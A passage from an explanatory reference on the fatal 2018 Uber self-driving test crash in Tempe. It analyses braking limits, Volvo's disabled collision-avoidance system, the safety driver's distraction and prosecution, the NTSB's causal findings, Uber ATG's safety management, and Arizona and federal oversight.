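The assumption that she stood still, by contrast, understates how much braking could have helped. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by almost half a second, and she would have walked about 0.8 metres further in that time. The car might then have missed her or struck only the bicycle, but the calculation cannot show which. Under the old limits, the delay would have been only about 0.04 seconds, too little to help her.

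The pause and the limits mattered only because the software predicted the collision so late, though late predictions are what a rule for emergencies has to handle. When Herzberg entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away, and braking at about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. That is well within the old limits, so by Uber ATG's definition it would not have been an emergency, and the ADS would have had no reason to suppress braking.

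### Why Volvo's systems were off

Volvo sold the XC90 with a collision-avoidance package called City Safety, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. This version could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. It is on by default in an ordinary XC90, and in Uber's test cars it worked normally whenever a person was driving. Volvo gave Uber ATG access to its systems so that they would switch off automatically when the ADS took over. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed active.

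Volvo and Uber ATG gave investigators two reasons for treating Volvo's AEB and Uber's ADS as incompatible. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

The lack of a priority rule was a reason to turn off City Safety's automatic braking but not its collision warning, which does not command the brakes. Radar interference was a reason to turn off both, since false or missing radar readings would affect warnings as much as braking. Interference could also have impaired the ADS, and a developer that expected its own system to do the driving had some reason to protect that system's sensors first.

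Uber ATG had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing on public roads, nine months after the crash. It had moved its own radars to another frequency, at which they still worked effectively, and had agreed with Volvo on which brake command would take priority in which circumstances. Volvo's warning and AEB have since stayed on while the ADS drives. The fix did not require new technology, though the NTSB does not record what the work cost or whether Uber ATG had considered doing it earlier.

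Switching off the backup, Volvo's AEB, mattered more because Uber's ADS could not do the same job. The AEB could brake even when it could not prevent a crash, and it had neither the one-second pause nor Uber ATG's limits. The NTSB concluded that in some respects the ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, accused Uber of choosing "to forgo a safety net" while it taught an unproven system to drive.

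### Would Volvo's system have saved her?

City Safety was off, so the module that would have logged its activity recorded nothing. Volvo therefore simulated the crash to find out what the system would have done. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and crossing angle based on the video.

In the simulation, the system detected that Herzberg was on a collision course when she was 50 metres (164 feet) away and fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

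The car could miss her without stopping. In the 17 successful cases, braking delayed it long enough for her to walk out of its path. Braking at 1.4 seconds instead of 1.2 also helped, because it gave the car roughly four more metres, about enough to make up for a quarter-second lag in the brakes.

There are several reasons for caution about this result:

- Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The real crash happened at night, and Herzberg was wearing a dark coat. Uber's sensors were different from Volvo's, so their success in detecting her does not show that Volvo's would have recognised her as promptly.
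- Each simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The video shows Herzberg looking towards the car about a second before impact, and a person who notices a car braking hard in front of her may stop or hurry.
- City Safety's pedestrian detection could avoid or soften collisions at speeds of up to 43 mph. The car was traveling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, and at nearly 45 mph when the warning sounded.
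- According to the NTSB, the system could take at most 28 mph off the car's speed for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that would leave an impact speed of at least 13 mph, which is hard to square with impacts below 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

Volvo made the system that Uber had switched off, so it also had an interest in the answer, which makes physical tests by other organisations valuable. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the crash car, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across its path. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. IIHS describes what appears to be the same test and says it took place in the dark. This result largely answers the worry about the 43 mph rating, and it does not depend on ideal sensors. But the NTSB's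 summary does not give the number of runs, the number of collisions or the impact speeds, so it cannot confirm the simulation's result of 17 out of 20.

Other tests took place at lower speeds. IIHS found the XC90 "extremely capable" of avoiding a pedestrian at 35 mph. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. At speeds of up to 37 mph, the S90 avoided an adult crossing the road. Both results support the claim that the system could brake for pedestrians. They are weaker evidence about a car traveling at 43 mph, which has about 35 percent more kinetic energy than at 37 mph and needs correspondingly more road to stop.

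The published verdicts vary in confidence. Zuby stated in the IIHS newsletter that City Safety "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". In an interview carried by Claims Journal (2018), he said more cautiously that it was possible Herzberg might not have died if the system had been able to intervene. The NTSB wrote that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The evidence suggests that Volvo's AEB would probably have lowered the impact speed by much more than the few miles per hour the car lost on its own. It is plausible, but less certain, that the car would have missed her altogether.

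Volvo's collision warning might have helped even if its automatic braking had not. It would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while the alert from Uber's ADS sounded only 0.2 seconds before. By the same arithmetic as before, a driver who began braking fully within about 1.3 seconds of Volvo's warning would have stopped short of Herzberg. The best-case reaction time is one second, and an operator who first had to look up from a phone would probably have needed more than 1.3 seconds. She would still have had time to slow the car before impact.

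## Why was the safety driver not watching, and why was she held responsible?

Uber ATG relied on the safety driver to make up for what its software could not yet do. According to the NTSB, she was instructed to watch the road and the automated driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over to prevent a collision. The company expected her to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software mislabelled an object. She therefore had to judge whether the car would cope without her. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for most of the time when that judgement could have saved Elaine Herzberg.

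### Where she was looking

The NTSB analysed the driver's glances using video from a camera inside the car. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent nearly 11 of those 31.5 minutes (34 percent) looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the 45 mph limit covers about a third of a mile. That look came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

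In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance began just before the radar first detected Herzberg and ended about a second before impact. She began to steer within roughly a second of looking up, which is about as fast as an alert driver can respond.

The evidence about what she was looking at is less direct. The camera shows her taking a phone from her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of view. Investigators found a slot there that could have held a phone where she could see it, but the video does not show whether she used it. Records from streaming companies show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. According to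 Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the programme was *The Voice*.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat. She also said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. At her sentencing in 2023, Newsday reported, her lawyers said instead that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors critique of the investigations, adds that she said she was only listening to the show, and he describes checking the messages as part of her job.

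The streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not that she was watching it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that she spent 34 percent of the time looking at her phone, a slightly stronger claim than the gaze data support. But neither of her accounts has a phone in the console, though the camera shows her putting one there. The NTSB's list of an operator's duties does not include reading messages on a phone, and Uber ATG's policy banned phone use at the wheel. If she was reading work messages, some of the responsibility for the distraction would shift to the company, but she would still have been looking away from the road.

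### How long a watching driver would have had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The car was at the end of a curve, coming out from under an overpass, when the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive one might not have noticed her yet. The car entered the straight 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, just after she had stepped into the neighbouring lane. She would then have been where a driver normally looks.

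A car travelling at 44 mph stops in 2.1 seconds if it brakes at 0.92 g, the most the road allowed. The NTSB concluded that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection, would have stopped before reaching Herzberg.

These limits seem to come from subtracting the stopping time from the time left before impact (5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5). But a braking car covers less ground per second than one at a steady speed, so this method understates how long the driver could have waited. This reference's own calculation, not the NTSB's, uses distance and gives a longer limit. From 20 m/s (the recorded 44.8 mph), a car braking at 0.92 g needs about 22 metres to stop. That leaves 52 metres to cover at 20 m/s, which takes 2.6 seconds. The limit is about 4.3 seconds when counted from the radar detection. A quarter-second lag in the brakes would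 reduce both figures by that amount.

Even an alert driver would probably need more than the best-case one second to react to a pedestrian appearing unexpectedly at night. A safety driver also had an extra reason to hesitate, because she was supposed to let the car handle whatever it could. But by the same calculation, even a driver who took three seconds to brake would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph instead of 39. The NTSB therefore seems right, and even a little cautious, in concluding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

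*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in Vasquez's situation, but she needed to do so only because she looked up so late. Green raises the better objection that people supervising an automated car respond more slowly than people driving, even when they are willing to watch. He criticises the Tempe police for ignoring this when they judged whether the crash was avoidable. The longer that delay, the less of the 2.6 seconds would have been left.

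### Why people stop watching a machine that works

The NTSB, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), describes automation complacency as the failure of a person in charge of an automated system to pay enough attention to it and its output, typically because the system seldom fails. It cites evidence from simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, aircraft crashes, and the grounding of a passenger ship. According to the research it summarises, people monitor better when the task is simple and notice failures less often when failures are rare.

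Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the ADS in control, covering more than 800 miles. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber ATG recorded only two incidents in which a car testing in autonomous mode struck something. One car hit a bent bollard, and another hit a parked car after its operator had taken over to avoid oncoming traffic. There were so few collisions partly because operators had been watching and had taken over in time to prevent others. An operator who judged the danger by the number of collisions would have wrongly concluded that a few seconds' inattention was safe.

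This makes a human monitor an awkward safeguard for a system that is improving. If Uber ATG had halved the number of dangerous errors its software made per mile, but its safety drivers had become twice as likely to miss each one, the number of uncaught errors per mile would have stayed the same. The real relationship may not be so exact, but a developer cannot assume that better software makes testing safer overall if the monitoring gets worse at the same time.

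An event earlier in the trip suggests another way monitoring can weaken. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that the ADS was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet and re-engaged the ADS within about ten seconds. A person who supervises a system that usually alerts them when they need to take over may come to wait for the alert, and on Mill Avenue the only alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Her earlier three-second response was also longer than the 2.6 seconds available after the car entered the straight, though a routine handover may not have seemed urgent.

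Drivers outside Uber also stopped watching. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars had driver-assistance systems that could steer and respond to slowing traffic but needed constant supervision. The NTSB summarizes the wider research as showing that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Crashes alone would be weak evidence for this, because nobody investigates the trips on which a driver watched properly, but the NTSB also relies on experiments that do not have this problem.

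### Complacency or a deliberate choice?

The safety driver did more than let her attention wander, because she was streaming a television programme at work. The NTSB describes her 26.5-second look as deliberate, but also calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

That description is defensible. Complacency, as the NTSB defines it, is about how well a person monitors the system, not why she monitors it badly. Vasquez could hardly have looked down for 26.5 seconds if she had been steering the car herself. In a statement he added to the NTSB's report, Landsberg asks why anyone would behave like this and points to the 73 successful trips. She was not the only one. Uber ATG seldom looked at its camera footage, but it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

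The opposing answer is that Vasquez chose to be distracted, and that "complacency" makes this decision sound like a lapse. She had put a phone in the console before the drive, and the programme started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She had therefore arranged the distraction before that night's driving gave her any reason to trust the ADS. She had also been reminded of the rule against using phones. *I'm the Operator* (True Story Award), the journalist Lauren Smiley's account of the case, describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". People also use phones in ordinary cars. Landsberg calls distracted driving an epidemic, which suggests that automation is not needed to explain it.

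The timing makes a momentary lapse less likely, but 73 earlier runs could have taught her to trust the car before that evening. Most plausibly, complacency made watching a programme seem safe, and she then chose to break a rule she knew. The NTSB's evidence cannot show how much the complacency and the choice each contributed. Finding out would require comparing her with operators who kept their phones away, to see how well they watched the road after dozens of uneventful laps.

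What an employer should do depends on why operators stop watching the road. Dismissing people who use phones removes deliberate rule-breakers but does little for an obedient operator whose attention fades. Shorter shifts help with fading attention but will not stop someone who has decided to watch television. After the crash, Uber ATG installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. Such a system can detect an operator looking away for any reason, but it cannot show whether someone facing the road is paying attention.

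### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS. It gives the reason as visual distraction by her personal phone throughout the trip. Below this it puts two further levels:

- **Contributing to the crash:** Uber ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate means of dealing with their complacency. The NTSB attributes all of these to an inadequate safety culture.
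- **Further factors:** the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

The statement omits the software's errors, which appear only in the report's findings. In one finding, the NTSB faulted Uber ATG for not managing the risk that its ADS would fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path. The statement's phrase about risk assessment may be meant to cover this, but it does not mention the misclassification or the delay in braking. The statement also omits NHTSA, although the NTSB addressed two recommendations to the agency and Landsberg criticised its inaction at length.

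The 19 findings are balanced quite differently. Two concern what Vasquez did wrong. Eleven concern Uber ATG, and only three of those are about improvements it made after the crash.

The statement is also firmer about Herzberg than the evidence supports. The NTSB said the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. But investigators could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. In its findings, the NTSB wrote only that her crossing was "possibly" due to drug use.

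Green argues that the NTSB's verdict on Vasquez contradicts its own analysis, because the agency explains that automation makes people bad at supervising it and then blames her for supervising it badly. He attributes this to a general tendency, shared by safety agencies and the public, to blame the person closest to an accident. Some of his details are wrong (he gives the ADS's braking limit as 7.1 g, ten times the real figure), but his argument does not depend on them.

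The NTSB can consistently hold that people are poor monitors, that this driver did not monitor, and that her employer should have expected it, so "contradiction" is too strong a word. Its decision to rank the driver's failure first is harder to defend. The crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching, but by the NTSB's own account earlier braking by the ADS would also have prevented it, and Volvo's system might have. The fact that her attention would probably have saved Herzberg is therefore no reason to rank her failure above the others, and the NTSB gives no other reason in its conclusions.

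Landsberg voted for the ranking, but his statement is hard to reconcile with it. He objects to the word "accident" because, he writes, the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. He also applies the term "automation complacency" to the company, which took the second operator out of its cars when testing seemed to be going well. If the crash was as predictable as he thinks, it mattered less which operator was in the seat that night. Rasmussen's argument about triggers leads to the same conclusion. Still, Landsberg writes that everyone bears some responsibility for intentional acts that affect their own safety. He is referring to Herzberg, but the remark would apply more strongly to someone whose acts endangered others.

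### The criminal case

Unlike the NTSB, prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The one-page letter refers to a thorough review of the evidence but gives no reasons.

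With Uber out of the case, the conflict of interest was gone, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She warned that the crash video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her decision came more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber ATG's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her view, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family by the time of her decision, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune.

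On 15 September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* says carries a minimum of one year in prison. Road-safety advocates objected that she was the only one facing charges. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) listed her employer, the carmaker and the people who designed the road as others whom prosecutors had not charged. Including the carmaker is odd, since Uber ATG had switched off the Volvo system that would probably have helped.

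The case ended without a trial on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Newsday quotes him as arguing that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

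Because of the plea, no jury had to decide which phone she had been looking at, what a reasonable operator would have seen, or whether she was the car's driver at all. The last question bears on Arizona's ban on viewing a television image while driving. Green rejects the word "driver" for her, noting that the standards body SAE International tells people using automation at this level that they are not driving. That advice makes sense for a finished product, but it is less convincing as a defence for someone whose employer was paying her to supervise an unfinished one.

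### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation. This may happen "accidentally or intentionally", according to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, so the idea does not require a company to have planned a scapegoat.

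Much of the Tempe case fits. Uber ATG's design relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies but did not alert her when one began. According to MIT Technology Review, the first headlines blamed Uber, but within days coverage shifted to the driver's distraction. Prosecutors charged her, not the company. Green says that Uber "escaped all liability", but this overlooks its settlement with the family. Uber also lost its permission to test in Arizona.

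The case for holding Vasquez responsible is nonetheless strong. MIT Technology Review describes operators as absorbing responsibility even when their part is small or unintentional, but hers was neither. She had an unobstructed view of Herzberg, had been trained to look out for jaywalkers, and could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, so she needed no unusual skill to prevent the crash. Watching the road was the main thing Uber ATG paid her to do, yet she had set up a television programme before the drive.

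Elish's argument is about where blame collects and does not depend on the operator being innocent, so none of this refutes it. Finding Vasquez culpable also does not reduce Uber's blame. But Tempe is a poor test of Elish's idea, because the same evidence that makes Vasquez look like a convenient target also gives prosecutors an ordinary reason to charge her. A better test would be a case in which a safety driver was watching the road, waited a moment to see whether the car would brake, and then braked half a second too late. Uber ATG's instructions made that mistake easy to make, and a decision to charge such a driver but not the company would be much harder to defend.

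## What did Uber and the regulators fail to control?

Uber ATG banned its safety drivers from using phones, put a camera in each test car that could catch violations, and made phone use punishable by dismissal. These measures did not stop Rafaela Vasquez from streaming a television programme at work, partly because the company rarely watched the footage. It also had no dedicated safety manager to notice this. Uber ATG could test on public roads without having to explain to Arizona or the federal government how it supervised its drivers.

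### Cameras that nobody watched

Uber ATG told investigators that managers at its test centres randomly checked video from the driver-facing cameras. According to the NTSB, the company admitted that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone might have broken a rule. It kept a record only when a check found a violation, so it could not show how many checks it had made.

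This makes it hard to tell how common phone use was from the 18 operators whom Uber ATG caught breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. If managers had checked only 20 people, nearly everyone they checked was breaking the rule, whereas 18 out of several hundred could mean that phone use was fairly rare. Uber ATG couldn't tell which was closer to the truth, but it knew it was catching more than one person a month with very little checking, and that was reason enough to check more often.

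The company also punished offenders less severely than its rules prescribed. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, one of the documents behind the final report, lists using a phone while operating a test car in the most serious of three disciplinary levels, for which the penalty was dismissal. Uber ATG dismissed nine of the 18 offenders and retrained the other nine. The NTSB does not describe the cases individually, and some may have been minor, since drivers could use a mounted, hands-free device for navigation. Still, a driver who saw a colleague return from retraining had some reason to doubt that phone use would lead to dismissal.

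Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber ATG had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and no colleague had reported her. The company had given her a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures whether a driver watches the road.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training, every test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, the "event tagger", sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. The tagger also called out road signs and talked to the base. In September and October 2017, Uber ATG gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

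Uber ATG told the NTSB that it put one person in each car because a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and because the company could then run more cars.

The staffing figures raise some doubt about how badly the Tempe centre needed to use fewer operators. Its 254 operators worked in ten teams, and according to the published shift times, three teams were on duty at the time of the crash. If the teams were the same size, about 76 operators were on duty for 40 cars, or nearly two per car. The real rosters may have differed, and people need breaks, so this rough calculation cannot show that Uber ATG's reason was false. But it suggests that the centre could have put a second person in many of its cars that night.

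The NTSB found that when Uber removed the second person from the car, it lost someone who could spot hazards the driver had missed and whose presence reminded her of what she was supposed to be doing. The driver also had to use the tablet herself, which meant looking away from the road at least occasionally.

The extra work with the tablet probably did not contribute to this crash, since the tablet's data show that Vasquez was not using it just before the impact. The absence of a colleague is more likely to have mattered. On the first lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds, and a colleague in the passenger seat would have had a good chance of noticing and telling her to stop, well before Elaine Herzberg began to cross.

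The switch to one operator per car in October 2017 may also have weakened the company's spot-checks, although the NTSB does not make this point. Uber ATG encouraged operators to report one another, and managers usually looked at video only after a report. Once operators worked alone, no colleague was in the car to notice phone use, so the company lost a likely source of reports. It did not make up for this by reviewing video routinely. Comparing the number of phone violations before and after the switch would help test whether it had this effect, but the NTSB gives only the total.

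A second operator would not have guaranteed Herzberg's safety. A tagger, as the second operator was called, would have spent part of the time looking at a laptop and had no brake pedal, and two bored people can distract each other. After Tempe, developers thought it prudent to use two operators. Uber ATG went back to two when it resumed testing, and by late 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania used two. These decisions do not show how many crashes a second operator prevents, and the NTSB offers no comparison of crash rates with one and two operators.

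### Who was responsible for safety?

The NTSB's final report states that Uber ATG had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. This is slightly overstated, since the NTSB's own factual report mentions a technical System Safety team at Uber ATG. But the company had no team or manager responsible for the safety of its test operations, including the drivers, their hours and the roads they used.

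That responsibility fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Someone who also has to keep test cars on the road has a reason to accept risks that an independent safety manager might refuse. Uber ATG described the move to a single operator as an "operational decision", and the NTSB's account of it mentions no formal risk assessment. After the crash, the company created a separate safety department and moved the operational safety and training teams into it, so they no longer answered to the people running the tests.

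Uber ATG did not always follow its own drug-testing policy. It had copied the policy from the federal rules for commercial drivers, which did not apply to its staff because the cars were too light. The policy called for tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. But nobody who joined after May 2017 took a test before starting work, and Vasquez joined in June. She never took one afterwards either. Her supervisor went to the scene of the crash but did not ask her to take a test.

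The missing drug tests did not cause the crash. A police expert in recognising drug use examined Vasquez at the scene and found no grounds for a test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment. The NTSB treats the missing tests as evidence about the company. It treats the company's handling of fatigue the same way, since fatigue also played no part in the crash. Uber ATG's only communication with its staff about fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being punished.

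Uber ATG's own review after the crash points to another problem that the NTSB's findings do not address. The review recommended guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads. It also recommended that the company "consistently require" software to pass its test-track and offline tests before road testing. The company would hardly have needed the second recommendation if it were already following it, so some software had probably reached public roads without passing every test. The recommendation does not show whether this was true of the version Vasquez was supervising.

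Press accounts make more serious claims. They describe pressure on Uber ATG to meet targets and a warning email that Robbie Miller, a manager there, sent shortly before the crash. The NTSB's findings rely on neither claim, and both claims carry less weight than the evidence it collected. The NTSB mostly documented a company that did not look for problems. If the press accounts are right, someone had found problems and told managers, who failed to act. Cameras and spot-checks would not fix that, because someone still has to act on the problems they reveal. After the crash, Uber ATG introduced a procedure that let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

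### Safety culture and the four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB attributes all of Uber ATG's contributing failures to an "inadequate safety culture". It defines safety culture as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation manages safety.

A safety management system (SMS) is more tangible, because it is a formal programme that an organisation can write down and audit. The idea is best known from aviation. The NTSB uses the Federal Aviation Administration's version, which has four parts, and it found lapses in all four. The last column of the table gives a judgement based on the evidence, not an NTSB finding.

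| Part of an SMS | Purpose | Lapse at Uber ATG | Bearing on the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, responsibilities and structure | No safety plan; sporadic drug testing | Indirect: nobody had the job of checking the other safeguards |
| Safety risk management | Decides what safeguards the operation needs | Too few backups for an unfinished ADS, with Volvo's automatic braking off and one operator in the car | Strong: either backup might have prevented the death |
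| Safety assurance | Checks that existing safeguards work and looks for new risks | Little review of driver-facing video | Strong: the company had no other routine way to discover a distracted driver |
| Safety promotion | Builds a safety culture through training and communication | No separate signature for the phone policy; uneven enforcement by supervisors | Weak: Vasquez knew the rule |

The lapse in safety promotion is the least convincing of these. The NTSB criticises Uber ATG for putting its phone ban in a general policy booklet instead of a document that each driver signed. But trainers had gone through the ban with Vasquez in her first week, and she had signed a form agreeing to follow the company's rules for drivers. A second signature would have made little difference, because she already knew that she was breaking the rule.

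The crash best fits a failure of safety assurance. Uber ATG had written a sensible rule and bought the equipment to enforce it, but did not check whether anyone obeyed the rule.

### Does "inadequate safety culture" explain the lapses?

The NTSB's reasoning may be circular. The agency treats Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy as a sign of an inadequate safety culture, then describes poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers as consequences of that culture. If such lapses are the only evidence for the culture, saying that it caused them labels them without explaining them.

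Avoiding that circular reasoning would require separate evidence of what people at Uber ATG valued and believed, and the NTSB gives little. The factual report lists eight company "norms" that supposedly guided safety. None of them mentions safety, and one begins "We make bold bets". But the list covered all of Uber, including its food-delivery and freight businesses, and corporate slogans are poor evidence of what engineers and managers think. After the crash, Uber ATG hired consultants to review its safety culture. The NTSB summarises their recommendations, including better ways for staff to give feedback to the head of the division, but not what they learned about attitudes there.

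By appealing to culture, the NTSB did at least claim that Uber ATG's safety lapses had a common cause. The company had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking system and a practical one for removing the second operator, but neither explains why it skipped drug tests, which were an established practice and already company policy. When several unrelated safeguards lapse at the same company, a common cause is more plausible than a series of separate mistakes.

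The common cause may have been that Uber ATG outgrew its management, which is a simpler explanation than culture. According to company officials, it began with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, about three years later. Even if everyone there cared a great deal about safety, the company might still have left the video unwatched and the drug tests undone, because it had not given anyone the time, authority and experience to check.

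This explanation leaves open why nobody created a safety manager's post. Uber's ride-hailing business had a safety team, so the parent company was familiar with the idea. The lack of one in a division that was testing unfinished cars in traffic looks like a matter of priorities, which are part of what people mean by culture. Culture may therefore explain why the post didn't exist, but the NTSB's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that the lack of a safety manager explains most of the particular lapses.

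The remedy depends on whether Uber ATG lacked the necessary safety jobs and checks or had managers who were willing to trade safety for speed. Most of what it did after the crash was structural. It hired people with more than 20 years of experience in safety management, had drivers individually sign the phone and disciplinary policies, and gave the NTSB records showing that it was now carrying out its drug tests. These changes should have gone a long way towards filling the missing jobs and checks. But if managers had been willing to trade safety for speed, the new department could prove itself only when it had to delay a schedule. By late 2019 the company was still testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the department may not yet have had to do that.

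### What Arizona and the federal government required

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car with an automated driving system fits this division badly. In his testimony *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate that it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. Each level of government could therefore leave regulation of these cars to the other, and both largely did so with Uber ATG.

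In August 2015, Arizona's governor issued Executive Order 2015-09, which directed state agencies to take any steps necessary to support the testing of self-driving cars. Its only requirement for how a car operated was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. According to the NTSB's summary of the order, the Arizona Department of Transportation could add rules but did not have to. The order also set up an oversight committee to advise on "how best to advance" testing. Like Uber ATG's head of operations, the state's officials were responsible for getting the cars onto the road and, if anyone was, for making sure they were safe.

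The governor issued a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required developers testing without a person in the car to confirm to the state in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its ADS failed, and met registration, licensing and insurance requirements. The NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these statements. Developers with a person in the car did not have to send one and only had to follow the laws that applied to any vehicle. Uber ATG always had someone in the car, so it submitted nothing.

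The state thus required the least of developers who relied on a safety driver. This made some sense, because an attentive driver can prevent crashes that the car would not avoid on its own. But a driver is a safeguard only while she is paying attention, and Arizona did not ask developers how they would ensure that.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had no standards for automated driving, and no federal standard required automatic braking, so Uber ATG broke none by switching off Volvo's system. In 2017, NHTSA published guidance listing 12 areas of safety and invited developers to describe their approach to each in a "safety self-assessment". Developers did not have to submit one, and NHTSA did not evaluate those it received. By the end of 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. Uber ATG submitted its assessment in November 2018, more than seven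 months after the crash.

NHTSA's guidance was especially weak on the issue that mattered most in Tempe, monitoring the driver's engagement. The agency "encouraged" developers to consider whether such monitoring would be "reasonable and appropriate", so Uber ATG could have considered it, decided against it and still followed the guidance.

### Would California or Pennsylvania have stopped the tests?

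California had required permits since 2014. To test with a person in the car, a developer had to train its operators, first test the system in controlled conditions, and make sure the operator was either driving or actively monitoring. It also had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the ADS had disengaged. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed each application and could ask for more information before approving it.

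The NTSB acknowledges that the reports on disengagements had a drawback. A developer can lower its count by setting its software to hand over control less readily, which may make the car more dangerous. A cautious developer whose software hands over control sooner will look worse in the reports.

Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG had its headquarters and also tested, had no guidance for testing automated vehicles before the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, a developer must describe how it will deal with driver fatigue and inattention. To test on roads with limits above 25 mph, it must either put a second person in the front of the car or show that it gives a lone driver enhanced training. The scheme is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied by late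 2019. Officials asked each of them for more information before granting a permit.

The rule on a second person is the most likely to have changed what happened in Tempe, where the speed limit was 45 mph. But Uber ATG might have met that rule with a training plan, since it already gave its drivers at least three weeks of training.

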